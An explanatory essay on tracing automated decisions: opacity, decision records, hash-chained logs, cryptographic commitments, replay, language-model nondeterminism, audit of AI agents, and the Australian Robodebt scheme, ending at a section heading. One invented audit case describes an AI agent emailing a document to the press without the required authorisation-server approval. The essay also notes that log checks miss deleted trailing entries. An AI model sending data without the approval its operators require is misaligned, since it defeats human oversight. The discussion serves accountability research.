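# Blackboxing in algorithmic decision-making: when a decision can be traced and when it cannot

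## What blackboxing means, and what it takes to trace a decision

Blackboxing is the process by which people stop seeing or questioning how a system works inside and see only its inputs and outputs. The term comes from the sociology of science, where the French philosopher Bruno Latour did most to spread it. It is now also used in law, public administration and computer science, often in arguments about automated decisions. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) count a decision about a person or organisation as automated if an algorithm makes it or if a human makes it based on an algorithm's output. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation is narrower, applying its stricter rules only to decisions that are solely automated and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under either definition, an automated decision is traceable when someone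 can later follow its steps and identify the people answerable for it.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies to a city housing office for a rent subsidy and two days later gets a letter refusing it. When she calls, the clerk finds the word "ineligible" and a date in her file. The clerk did not make that determination and cannot see the basis for it. The clerk's supervisor knows that a contractor's software works out eligibility from the application form and other agencies' data. The IT department can restart the software but does not know which income figure it used that day. The contractor says that the rules are proprietary and that it has updated the program twice since then. Everyone involved may have done their job properly, but the refusal stands and nobody in the office can explain it.

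### How a box closes, and what reopens it

Latour took the phrase "black box" from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Cyberneticians draw a box in place of machinery too complex to describe, and note only its inputs and outputs. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) opens with a computer scientist in Paris in 1985 who uses an Eclipse MV/8000 computer to display a picture of the DNA double helix. He has no doubts about either. Yet in 1951 James Watson and Francis Crick could not tell whether the molecule had two strands or three, and in 1980 the engineers who built the computer were struggling to keep a prototype running for more than a few seconds. At those earlier dates, Latour finds that chemistry was mixed up with deadlines and a rival chemist's reputation, and chip design with company politics. By 1985 none of this is visible to users, who consult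 the manual if they want to know about the machine.

In the glossary to a later book, *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) describes blackboxing as the way technical work is "made invisible by its own success". Once a machine runs well, people attend to its inputs and outputs and forget the rest, without anyone having to conceal it. At least for the clerk, this explains the housing office better than secrecy does, because she stopped asking how the office works out eligibility after years of having no reason to.

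Black boxes can also reopen. Latour's example is an overhead projector that breaks down during a lecture. People in the room had hardly noticed it, but when repairers gather round to adjust a lens and tighten a bulb, it turns out to consist of many parts, each a small black box itself. Latour draws seven stages between a set of unconnected things and a single object that nobody notices, and an assembly can move through them in either direction. For a box that has not broken, *Science in Action* offers another route, which is to go back to the time and place where people were still arguing about it. With decision software, that would mean going back to the tender documents, the test results and the emails in which somebody settled on a threshold.

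Reopening the black box is harder with decision software than with a projector, because errors are harder to notice. When a projector fails, the lecture stops and everyone in the room knows. A wrong refusal arrives in the same kind of letter as a right one, and the office's work goes on. The applicant is best placed to notice the error but usually knows least about the system. Decision software can therefore seem successful to the people who run it while it gets many cases wrong, and the box tends to stay closed until somebody complains or sues.

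### A hidden mechanism and a flight recorder

"Black box" also means a flight recorder, and this meaning matters at least as much. According to Harvard Design Magazine's *black box*, the phrase began in the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command in the Second World War, as a name for primitive computers that guided night raids. The mathematician Norbert Wiener then brought the term into cybernetics. In 1954 an Australian researcher, David Warren, developed the first device meant for use after an accident, the flight recorder, which is what most people now picture when they hear the term.

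Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, starts his 2015 book *The Black Box Society* from the term's double meaning. A black box can be a system whose inputs and outputs we observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other, or a recording device like the monitors in planes, trains and cars. Pasquale complains that people now live with both, because firms record them ever more closely and they cannot find out what the firms do with the recordings.

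The flight recorder is the more hopeful meaning of "black box" for anyone who wants to trace a decision, because crash investigators can cope with a very complicated aircraft so long as the recorder was running. The housing applicant's refusal is hard to trace partly because the contractor hides how the program works, but the lack of a record is probably the bigger obstacle. If somebody had stored her income figure, the version of the program and the rule that produced "ineligible", a competent outsider with access to the file could have checked the refusal in an afternoon. The office holds plenty of data about her, including payslips, bank statements and past addresses, but almost none about its own conduct.

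### Why a decision is hard to see into

*Looking inside the black box* (2025) notes the growing use of the term "black box" in writing on economics and politics that has nothing to do with AI. But calling something a black box doesn't explain why nobody can see into it, and what would help depends on the reason. The researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three of the causes of this opacity, mainly with algorithmic models in mind, and Cobbe and colleagues apply them to the whole process around a model.

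Secrecy is one cause of blackboxing. Cobbe and colleagues cite an Australian applicant who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from a third party and was protected by intellectual property. Someone could have explained the calculation but had legal grounds to decline.

Another obstacle is lack of technical skill. Even if the contractor relents and hands over its program, the several thousand lines of code will be no more useful to the housing clerk than the refusal letter, although any decent programmer could read them.

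Burrell's remaining kind of opacity is a mismatch between machine and human reasoning, and it affects even the programmer. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, uses the common example of a program that learns to recognise cats. Its makers give it pictures labelled to show which ones contain a cat. The program adjusts itself until it can sort new pictures, but the makers do not know exactly how it does this. They can print out every number in the model, but the numbers do not translate readily into reasons a person would give.

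Cobbe and colleagues add another kind, unwitting opacity, which arises when the people who design, buy and run a system do not think to record the organisational side of it. For example, a manager in the housing office might tighten a setting to clear a backlog and leave no note. Within a year, nobody can say when the rule changed or why, even though no trade secret or difficult mathematics is involved. This may well be the worst kind of opacity for tracing a decision. A court order can force disclosure, an expert can read code, and better tools may make a model easier to understand, but none of these can recover a record that nobody made.

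An office can also supply too much information. Answering the applicant's request with forty thousand pages of unsorted log files is strategic opacity if the office means to wear her out, and inadvertent opacity if nobody asked what she needed. The motive makes little difference to her. Cobbe and colleagues take both concepts from research on a "transparency paradox", in which greater visibility leaves people knowing less.

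Several of these causes can apply at once, so a learned model may still baffle everyone after the secrecy is lifted. Much technical research tries to make models explainable, which addresses the lack of skill and the mismatch of reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that this focus can even increase unwitting opacity, because people who think the model is the whole problem neglect to document the rest of the process. They propose keeping records across the entire process, and expect this to reduce much of the secrecy as well as the unwitting opacity. They are surely right about unwitting opacity but seem optimistic about secrecy. A record doesn't help the applicant if its owner may lawfully withhold it, so record-keeping needs to be paired with a duty to disclose.

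### Following the steps and reaching a person

People use "tracing" to mean two things. The first is establishing which data came in and from where, which version of the program ran, what it put out, who saw the output and what that person then did. The second is explaining why that input led to that output. An investigator can do the first even if one of the steps is a learned model that nobody understands, provided the file records what went into the model and what came out, but cannot do the second from the file. Whether the file is enough depends on the complaint. If the program used a wrong income figure, the file is enough to settle the matter. If the applicant suspects that the program marks down people from her district, someone will have to run the same version again with only the address changed.

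The other part of tracing a decision is finding who must answer for it. This can succeed even when nobody can follow the steps. Johnson cites a policy statement by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computing, which would hold institutions responsible for what their algorithms decide even when nobody can explain in detail how the algorithms reached those decisions. It can also fail when the steps are easy to follow. An office may rely on a simple spreadsheet formula that no one remembers approving.

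Johnson recounts that early writers on AI worried about a "responsibility gap". If the makers of a system cannot understand how it reaches its results, it seems that nobody can fairly be blamed for them. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven responded with an account of what it takes for humans to keep meaningful control of an autonomous system. Part of that account is the tracing condition, which requires that, for any outcome, at least one person in the history of the system's design or use be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

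This condition is stricter than it sounds, and signing a letter is not enough to meet it. The housing clerk signs the refusals but does not know what the software is capable of. The contractor's programmer knows the software well but may not know that the city sends out its results without reviewing them. The manager who signed the contract accepts that the office is responsible for the refusals but understands very little about the program. The condition requires one person to meet all of it, and each of these three meets only part.

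Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, described in 1996 how organisations get into this position through what she called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a system, there may be no one whose own contribution is enough to justify blaming them for a harm, and each can point to somebody else. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of faulty software, missing hardware safeguards and poor handling of early reports. To keep someone accountable for such harms, Nissenbaum proposed, among other measures, strict liability for the producers of important software, which gives an injured person someone to hold to account before anyone has worked out who did what.

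Latour's theory fits awkwardly with the tracing condition because it treats action as the property of a whole association of people and things. In *Pandora's Hope*, he writes that airlines fly, not Boeing 747s, and that the gunman and the gun must share responsibility for a shooting. He also describes a speed bump on a university campus. Engineers built the order to slow down into concrete, and the bump still slows drivers when no engineer or policeman is there. The example describes very well what happens when an office writes its rules into software, but it doesn't help much in deciding who should answer for a refusal. A court or an ombudsman needs to trace the refusal to at least one human being, as the tracing condition requires.

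Johnson builds on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a regulator, a parliament, a professional body or a group of angry citizens, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that each needs different information in a different form. Tracing a decision to a manager whom nobody is entitled to question only identifies the actor. Johnson adds that demands for an explanation can help to create the duty to give one, and she thinks that duty is still developing for algorithmic decisions.

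### Objections to opening the box

In a 1993 essay about opening the black box and finding it empty, the political theorist Langdon Winner criticized social constructivism, a school of research that explains technologies through the groups who argued over their design. He complained that such studies follow the people who had a say and overlook those who never got one, take little interest in what a technology does to people once it is in use, and avoid passing judgement on it. Applied to the housing office, his criticism suggests that even a flawless reconstruction of the refusal might leave out why the city wanted to pay fewer subsidies and who could have stopped it. Similarly, *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, a commentary from the research institute Data & Society, calls algorithmic transparency a false hope that obscures the real politics.

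Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, offer something like a reply from Latour's side. They start from a loop in public debate. People want to regulate algorithms because they seem powerful, but the algorithms prove inscrutable, which stalls regulation and makes them seem even more powerful. To get out of the loop, Jaton and Vinck turn to Latour's later writing on politics, in which an issue can be political in different ways at different times. For example, the shape of a seawall is a matter for engineers until Hurricane Katrina floods New Orleans. It then becomes a public controversy, and soon a question about whether the government can protect its citizens. On this view, power is often most effective in routines that nobody disputes, and historical research and fieldwork can bring those routines back into dispute.

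That answers part of Winner's criticism. But Jaton and Vinck find that open confrontation over algorithms, between sides that know who their adversaries are, has so far been missing. Winner's criticism still means that any investigation should find out who had the power to change the outcome, as well as how it came about.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal and question the assumption that seeing a system means knowing how it works and being able to govern it. Someone who has read every line of the subsidy program still does not know how the clerks treat its output, or what happens to applicants who appeal. Ananny and Crawford would rather hold systems accountable by "looking across them" than by looking inside. Cobbe and colleagues agree. They propose reviewability, which means designing a whole decision process,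 including the people in it, so that its records allow later review. The objection to transparency counts heavily against only publishing code, but much less against tracing decisions. Looking inside is still necessary for some errors, because no amount of looking across the housing office will reveal that the program reads a monthly income as a weekly one.

In 2019, the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether critics of algorithms apply a double standard, since human decision-makers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect a caseworker's brain, and people are unreliable at explaining their own motives, yet offices and courts accept the reasons they give. Zerilli and colleagues see no reason to demand more of software than the sort of explanation people give one another. Much of this argument is sound, and it should be enough to reject the idea that a decision is untraceable unless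 somebody can account for every calculation in the model.

The opacity of human reasoning does not show that software is treated more harshly than officials, however. English administrative law, from which Cobbe and colleagues derive their framework, has let courts review officials' decisions for decades without access to their thoughts. Judges examine the process around the decision, and asking for the same kind of evidence about a program applies the same standard. Officials and programs also differ in ways unrelated to opacity. A forum can question a caseworker about her reasons, and her employer can discipline her. Neither can do this to a program, so a person has to answer for it. A wrong setting also affects every applicant in the city, whereas a caseworker's bad habits affect only her own cases. Adding a human reviewer might supply the missing answerability, if reviewers notice the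 software's mistakes in practice.

### What to ask of an automated decision

How far anyone can trace a particular decision depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did the system decide, and what did people decide? The official description may mislead here. A score that clerks always follow is a decision in all but name.
2. Who reviewed the output, and with what power? A reviewer who lacks the authority to override the system, or the time to read the file, gives the forum a name and little else.
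3. What did anyone record at the time? An account that an office puts together after a complaint is weaker evidence than a record it made before it knew there would be one.
4. Who later reconstructed the decision, and how? A court that can compel documents will get further than an applicant with a telephone.
5. What stayed hidden, and was the cause secrecy, lack of skill, a model that does not translate into reasons, a record that nobody made, or a heap of paper that nobody could use?

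## What a traceable decision record contains

Cobbe and colleagues modelled reviewability on English administrative law, whose rules concern how an official reaches a decision more than what she decides. The official may take advice but may not hand the whole decision to someone else. She must consider everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and the facts she relies on must be accurate. She must not discriminate unlawfully or even appear biased. She has no general duty to give reasons, although not giving them for a serious decision can be unlawful. When she does give reasons, judges treat them mainly as evidence of how she reached the decision.

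A court can apply most of these rules to a program without understanding the model inside. To find out whether a housing program considered something irrelevant, a judge can look at which factors the designer selected, which data the developers used for training and which inputs the program received for that decision. Cobbe and colleagues would apply only the method to private firms, not the legal standards for public bodies. The method is to treat a decision as a long process and keep suitable records wherever a person does something that affects it or a machine processes data.

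The method cannot resolve complaints about the rule itself. If a city sets the income cutoff for a rent subsidy so low that hardly anyone qualifies, officials can apply the cutoff without error, and a refused applicant will have to complain to the politicians who set it.

### Twelve steps, from procurement to disclosure

Cobbe and colleagues divide the process into four stages with twelve steps. The commissioning stage covers procurement, defining the problem and assessing the system's likely impact. In the housing office, the records would include the tender, the contract and the minutes of the meeting where managers decided to buy the software. The contract should let the city audit the supplier or compel it to hand over information. That term might have helped the Australian rent-subsidy applicant.

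Model building consists of collecting data, preparing it, training a model and testing it. Developers make choices at this stage that seem routine but later determine the outcome of cases, such as how to fill in missing figures. They also choose what to test for. Critics of an American program that predicted reoffending found that among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high risk rating. The developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. Cobbe and colleagues note that these two ideas of fairness are mathematically incompatible, so the developers should record which one they chose so that others can challenge it.

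The decision-making stage covers deployment, use and consequences, from staff training to the letter sent out and what follows from it. The investigation stage covers audit and disclosure, including a note of who opened the records and what the office released to whom.

The computer scientist Joshua Kroll asks for similar breadth in *Outlining Traceability* (2021). In his account, tracing a system means establishing how it worked, how its makers created it and why. Kroll drew requirements from AI principles and policy documents around the world, compared them with the tools available to software developers, and found gaps between the two.

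For the use step, Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from the manual. Under the housing office's manual, clerks may be required to compare every refusal with the applicant's payslips. Clerks with forty refusals to process before lunch may skip that check, and an investigator who has only the manual would wrongly conclude that they did it.

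Cobbe and colleagues also say that the information an office keeps should be relevant to what somebody may have to answer for, accurate, proportionate to the scrutiny it must support, and comprehensible to the people who will judge it. They take "accurate" to include complete and representative, and completeness can conflict with proportionality. A complete account of how a program handled one application might run to thousands of lines, more than a tribunal needs or could read. Cutting it down is also risky, because a partial record that reveals a problem in one place can draw attention away from the cause elsewhere.

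### A record of one refusal

Suppose the housing office had kept a proper record when it refused the woman's application for a rent subsidy. The details below are invented, but the fields follow Cobbe and colleagues' suggestions for recording how a system is used and the consequences of its use.

| Field | Entry | Question it answers | What the office loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and source | Pay of $1,950, from the tax agency's file of 10 March; pay period blank | Which facts did the program use, and who supplied them? | Any way to tell a wrong fact from a wrong rule |
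| Model and rule version | Version 4.2; limit of $2,400 a month; a blank pay period counts as weekly (operations manager approved this on 14 January) | Which rules applied, and who approved them? | The right program to test; version 4.4 may no longer have the fault |
| Output | Monthly income $8,450; "ineligible" | What did the program conclude before anyone acted? | The line between the program's part and the clerk's |
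| Screen | "Ineligible: income over limit", with no figures | What could the clerk have noticed? | A defence for a clerk whom managers blame for missing a figure she never saw |
| Time spent | 11 seconds | Could anyone have checked the result? | Evidence that a signature was only a signature |
| Action | Confirmed | Did the clerk follow the output or override it? | Any count of how often clerks disagree with the program |
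| Reason | "Income over limit", from a menu; comment box empty | On what ground did the clerk act? | A reason that dates from before the complaint |
| Name or role | Clerk 117; no power to override | Who has to answer, and for how much? | A person to question |
| Notice | Letter of 12 March, full text, appeal deadline | What did the applicant learn, and when? | Proof of whether she could have appealed in time |

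With this record and the woman's payslips, an outsider can find the mistake in a few minutes. Her employer pays her $1,950 a month, so she qualifies. The tax agency left the pay period blank, and the program treated her monthly pay as weekly, which raised her monthly income to $8,450 ($1,950 × 52 ÷ 12). No single field would have been enough to find the mistake. The input figure and the arithmetic are correct, but the fault is in a rule about missing data that was added to the system two months before she applied.

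The record also changes who has to answer for the refusal. Clerk 117 signed it, but her screen didn't show the figures and she couldn't override the result. The operations manager had approved the default. If the office had recorded only the clerk's number, as many offices would, the complaint would have gone no further than her.

Some fields in a decision record are weaker evidence than others. When a clerk picks a reason from a menu of four, on a screen that has already proposed one, her choice may reflect the menu more than her thinking. Software can record the input, version, output and time automatically, but a person has to write down the real reason. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. 87% of respondents said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system, and 47%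 said it still kept some records by hand.

If the program had been a trained model with no written rules, the office would also need to store the score and the cut-off that turned the score into a refusal. It should then store the input data both as it arrived and as it entered the model, after the program had filled gaps and converted units.

### Making a later edit show

A record is useful only if nobody has changed it since it was made. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that logs are ordinary files, which people can rewrite to describe events that never happened. Intruders often do this to hide their activity. One defence is to send the log to a separate machine that few people can access. Another is to link the entries so that any change can be detected.

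The link relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short string called its hash. The same text always gives the same hash, while changing one comma gives a completely different one, and for a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash of the entry before it:

h(i) = H(record(i) || h(i−1))

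The two bars mean "joined to", and h(0) is a fixed starting value. The table has three entries from the log for the refusal. The four-character hashes are made up. Hashes from SHA-256, a common hash function, have 64 characters.

| i | record(i) | h(i) in the original log | h(i) recomputed after an edit to entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tax agency file: pay $1,950, pay period blank | 7c1e | e3d8 |
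| 2 | Version 4.2: monthly income $8,450, ineligible | b940 | 5a07 |
| 3 | Clerk 117 confirms | 25fa | 91cc |

After the complaint, someone at the contractor changes "pay period blank" to "pay period weekly", which would shift the blame to the tax agency. The edited entry now hashes to e3d8, but the log still holds 7c1e, so a check fails at entry 1. If the forger replaces 7c1e with e3d8, the check fails at entry 2, because that entry's hash, b940, was computed using the old one. Repairing entry 2 makes the check fail at entry 3. To hide one changed word, the forger has to recompute every hash from entry 1 to the end of the log.

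A computer can do that almost instantly, so the chain offers little protection against the person who runs it unless someone else holds a recent hash. If the office had sent 25fa to the city auditor on the evening of 12 March, the forged log, which ends in 91cc, would not match. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses the same arrangement to control what AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as sending email, may do. Its check reports the first break in the chain and whether the cause is a gap in the numbering, a wrong predecessor or an altered row. Operators can deposit the latest hash in outside storage that accepts additions but not changes. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise warns that outsiders still have to trust an organisation that runs its own log, even if the log only accepts additions.

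All of this uses existing cryptography. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces linked hashes to work on time-stamping by Haber and Stornetta. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites, already uses a tree-shaped relative of the hash chain at internet scale.

### Fixing a rule before using it

Even if the log is unaltered, the applicant may still suspect that the office made up a rule to turn her away. The office could publish the program, but the contractor objects, and some public bodies have better reasons for secrecy. A tax authority that published its rule for choosing whom to audit would help tax cheats. Kroll and colleagues propose a cryptographic commitment, which they compare to a document in a sealed envelope.

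In a simple version, the office takes the program's code, m, and a long random number, r, and publishes the hash c = H(r || m) before it accepts any applications. Nobody can work out the code from c. The random number matters most when the secret is short, such as somebody's income, because without it an outsider could hash every plausible figure until one matched. If the case reaches court, the office hands over m and r, and an expert computes the hash again. A match means the office had this exact code on the day it published c, because it has no practical way to find another program and number that produce the same hash. Kroll and colleagues suggest publishing commitments in a newspaper or the Federal Register, the official journal of the US government, so that nobody can dispute the date.

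Kroll and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs to show that the office used the program on this applicant, which a commitment alone cannot establish. These proofs let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The office commits separately to the program, her data and the result, then proves that the committed program, applied to the committed data, gives the committed result. Anyone can check the proof without seeing any of the three. The same technique can prove that the result would have been the same for a man. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* adapts both tools to court-ordered surveillance, where judges, police and companies would publish commitments to actions that they have to hide from the targets.

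Kroll and colleagues call the goal procedural regularity, meaning that an authority fixed a rule beforehand and applied it consistently. Version 4.2 of the housing program would meet this standard. It counted every blank pay period as weekly, so the proof for this refusal would be valid even though the refusal was wrong. Kroll and colleagues accept that a regular procedure can carry out a bad policy. They also concede that a dishonest office could publish a meaningless string or destroy the number needed to open its commitment. Outsiders would then know that the office had misbehaved but not how, and an overseer might have to punish it and assume the worst about the missing file. Requiring a zero-knowledge proof at the outset would prevent the office from publishing a meaningless string.

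*Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply by Kim (2017), argues that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. This is right but barely weakens the case for commitments. Kroll and colleagues themselves describe the methods for policing discrimination as less robust than those for procedural regularity. The practical obstacle is probably more serious, because Kroll and colleagues warn that the tools cannot fix a badly designed system afterwards. Developers have to build them in from the start, so the housing office would have needed to ask for them in its tender.

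### Running the decision again

A more direct check is replay, running the same version on the same inputs to see whether it gives the same output. Replay works well on fixed rules. An expert who gives version 4.2 an income of $1,950 and a blank pay period will get $8,450 every time. Changing the blank to "monthly" will change the result from "ineligible" to "eligible", so replay can identify the cause as well as confirm the log. *PerceptFence* (2026) reports that repeated runs on the same test data and settings match bit for bit for a program that filters what an AI assistant receives during screen sharing. The program contains no machine learning.

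Randomness makes a decision harder to replay. The US State Department holds an annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, and Kroll and colleagues found that its software appeared to take random numbers from the computer's operating system, so running it again would have drawn different winners. Some would-be immigrants suspected favouritism, and programming errors and lax management had led to wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Kroll and colleagues recommend using a recorded seed, a small number from which the program calculates all its seemingly random choices, so that the same seed always gives the same winners. Officials should not control where the seed comes from, because they could try one after another until a friend won. The seed might come partly from a public draw of numbered balls, or from digits that applicants write on their forms.

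A language model can produce "refuse" for a file on Monday and "refer to a supervisor" for the same file on Tuesday. The model gives each possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. An operator can have the software always take the most probable word, but the output may still vary, because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. Standard computer arithmetic gives 0.6000000000000001 for (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.6 for 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A server may group its sums differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. When two words are almost equally probable, a difference this small can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then change too.

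The model version used for a decision may also no longer be available. Companies that offer models over the internet replace and withdraw them, and customers usually cannot keep a copy. If an office used such a model in March and the company withdrew it in August, nobody can replay the decision for an appeal in October, however good the log is. An office that runs a downloadable model on its own machines can keep the files. Systems that update themselves after every decision pose a related problem, which Kroll and colleagues described in 2017. Any rule an office discloses about such a system is out of date by the time someone has analysed it.

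Even if the model is still available, a replay that gives a different answer is hard to interpret. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads 99 times in 100. If an official reports tails, nobody can show that he cheated, because tails was always possible. Likewise, one replay that ends in "eligible" does not show that someone forged the original refusal. A reviewer could instead run the case a hundred times. If 96 runs end in refusal, the original was typical. If only four do, the applicant can fairly complain that the office left her rent to chance. The runs show how the model generally behaves, but the reviewer still needs the stored output to know what it produced on the day.

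An office that uses a language model should put most of its effort into storing the original run. The record needs the full prompt (including any standing instructions that the clerk never sees), the documents that the software retrieved, the exact version and settings, and the whole output. *NovaFabric* describes a way to seal the record of an agent's complete run with a signature and a trusted timestamp. It notes that older methods for sealing software assume a fixed sequence of steps, which is a poor fit for an agent whose path branches and depends partly on chance. Reviewers can go through a sealed run step by step, but the stored output doesn't show whether the model would produce it again.

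### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one, so it won't reveal that a clerk ticked "payslip checked" without opening the payslip. One person in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described coworkers who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. A chained log of every edit might have exposed them, but it would not have exposed someone who entered the convenient figure at the start.

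A valid chain also doesn't show that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a logging system for AI agents, is designed to reveal whether anyone has altered, deleted or reordered recorded events. It lists completeness as a non-goal because it cannot guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. The check in *PerceptFence* accepts an empty log. It also accepts a log after someone has removed the last entries, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain.

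Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, offers the most practical response to both problems, which is to pay attention to who writes each record. In an invented case, a firm claims that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks to confirm in its chat window. The agent logs the confirmation, and the mail gateway logs the delivery. But the firm's policy requires prior permission from a separate authorisation server, which has no record of granting it. If the server's log is complete, this one email contradicts the claim, regardless of what the agent logged. Supporting the claim is much harder, because an auditor needs evidence that the records cover every email and that each email complied. If a necessary record is missing and nothing else contradicts the claim, Zhao calls the claim undecidable.

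The housing office might claim that a clerk reviews every refusal. To test this, an auditor would first have to define a review and establish which months the claim covers, then find records that the contractor's software did not write. If the mailroom posted 412 refusal letters in March and the decision log contains 409 refusals, three refusals are missing from the log. However, this comparison depends on the mailroom's records, and an application that the software dropped without sending a letter would appear in neither record. Zhao accepts that this limit applies to any pair of records.

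Formal standards are still at an early stage. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the European Union's AI Act, which requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, are converging on record-keeping. According to Zhao, as of September 2026 a draft on AI agents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, required tamper-evident audit records with at least seven fields. These included the action an agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email. A comparable record of a benefit decision would show that the program calculated an income but not the figure. OWASP, a software security group, does ask for such details in its guidance. A NIST draft on documentation covers datasets and models and leaves whole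 systems to future work. None of these drafts creates a legal duty, and those that Zhao reviewed do not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Older engineering standards define traceability more broadly. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes one, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the degree to which people can establish relationships between things such as requirements, system elements and tasks. The housing record does this well by connecting the refusal to a version, the version to a manager's approval, and the letter to a clerk. But *From Traceability to Justifiability* argues that a traced record doesn't show whether the action was justified. Somebody still has to judge whether a city may treat a blank box as evidence of a high income.

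### Cost, privacy and overload

Recording everything would be expensive. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that produced gigabytes of audit data within minutes, and note that logging can slow down systems that have to respond in real time. Cobbe and colleagues reply that they never proposed recording everything, and that an office should use the four tests to select what it keeps. But someone has to make that selection before anything has gone wrong, and it will often be someone who would prefer not to have certain records. Few managers would have thought to document how the program treats a blank pay period. Still, expense is a weak objection to recording individual decisions by a simple program, because the refusal record fits on a page and the city could store millions of them cheaply. The objection is stronger for agents and model development, which involve far more steps.

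Overload is easier to handle, at least in principle, because a tribunal can start with the one-page record and ask for the log behind a field when somebody disputes it. Cobbe and colleagues leave it to later research to develop tools that make raw logs readable.

Privacy is the hardest of the three objections. A file detailed enough to explain a refusal contains a person's income, employer and address, and Cobbe and colleagues expect that police and surveillance programmes may take an interest in it. They call for encryption, strict limits on access and a record of every access. *aiAuthZ* describes a way to delete content without breaking the chain. Each row's hash covers a digest of the content, so the operator can erase the encrypted content after a set period and the chain will still verify. The fact and outcome of each decision remain, but without the income figure nobody can find the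 kind of mistake that version 4.2 made. An office that uses this method therefore has to keep the content at least until the time for appeals has run out. Deletion can also hinder audits of whole groups. Chappidi and colleagues recount a British case about police face recognition in which the system deleted the images of people it did not recognise, to protect their privacy, and this hindered later attempts to test it for fairness.

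Staff have privacy interests too. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 47% said their organisation used the records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 of the 100 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". But 58% said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and most of those thought the change was for the better. The researchers recruited respondents through an online platform and relied on self-reports, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

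The entry "11 seconds", the time the clerk spent on the file, may be the most useful one in the housing record for the applicant's lawyer, but a manager would also use it to rank clerks by speed. Once clerks know that, some will leave files open without working on them, and the recorded times will no longer show how long they spent on each case. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that organisations restrict the use of such records for worker surveillance. The housing office could show the times to a tribunal or an auditor but not to the clerks' line managers.

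## Robodebt and automated welfare decisions in Australia

The invented housing program went wrong because it treated monthly pay as weekly. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government made a similar mistake on a national scale, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt. The government assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly across the year, and used the result to claim back welfare payments. Anyone could have found the fault with simple arithmetic, yet the government took four years to abandon the method. It has since adopted a more complicated formula to decide how much home care older people get, and has told its assessors that they may not overrule the result.

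### How averaging created a debt

Unemployment and student benefits in Australia depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings during the year to Centrelink, the government's benefits service, while employers report yearly totals to the tax office. Under Robodebt, a computer divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with what the recipient had reported. If the recipient had reported less, it treated the difference as undeclared income. Peter Whiteford, a professor of public policy who later analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, warned about this method in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time that officials could not possibly have used it.

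Take a woman who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the tax year, loses her job, and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefit with no income. Each fortnight she truthfully reports zero. The tax office has a correct total of A$13,000, which averages out at A$500 a fortnight. Real thresholds varied, but suppose that recipients could earn A$100 a fortnight without penalty and lost 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. The computer would conclude that Centrelink had overpaid her in all 13 fortnights:

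13 × (A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$2,600

She owes nothing. The yearly total and the arithmetic were both accurate, but someone who earned a steady A$500 a fortnight all year and hid it while on benefit would have the same total, and that person would owe A$2,600. Averaging could also err in a recipient's favour. If the woman had drawn benefit all year and declared her wages, the correct reduction would have been A$5,850 (13 × A$900 × 0.5), provided her full benefit was at least A$450 a fortnight. Averaging gives only A$5,200 (26 × A$400 × 0.5).

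Income averaging is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly change, and few people on benefits have such steady earnings. Whiteford points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it works especially badly for students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. If a student works full-time after finishing a degree, averaging can make it look as if she was also working during her exams.

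### Moving the work to the recipient

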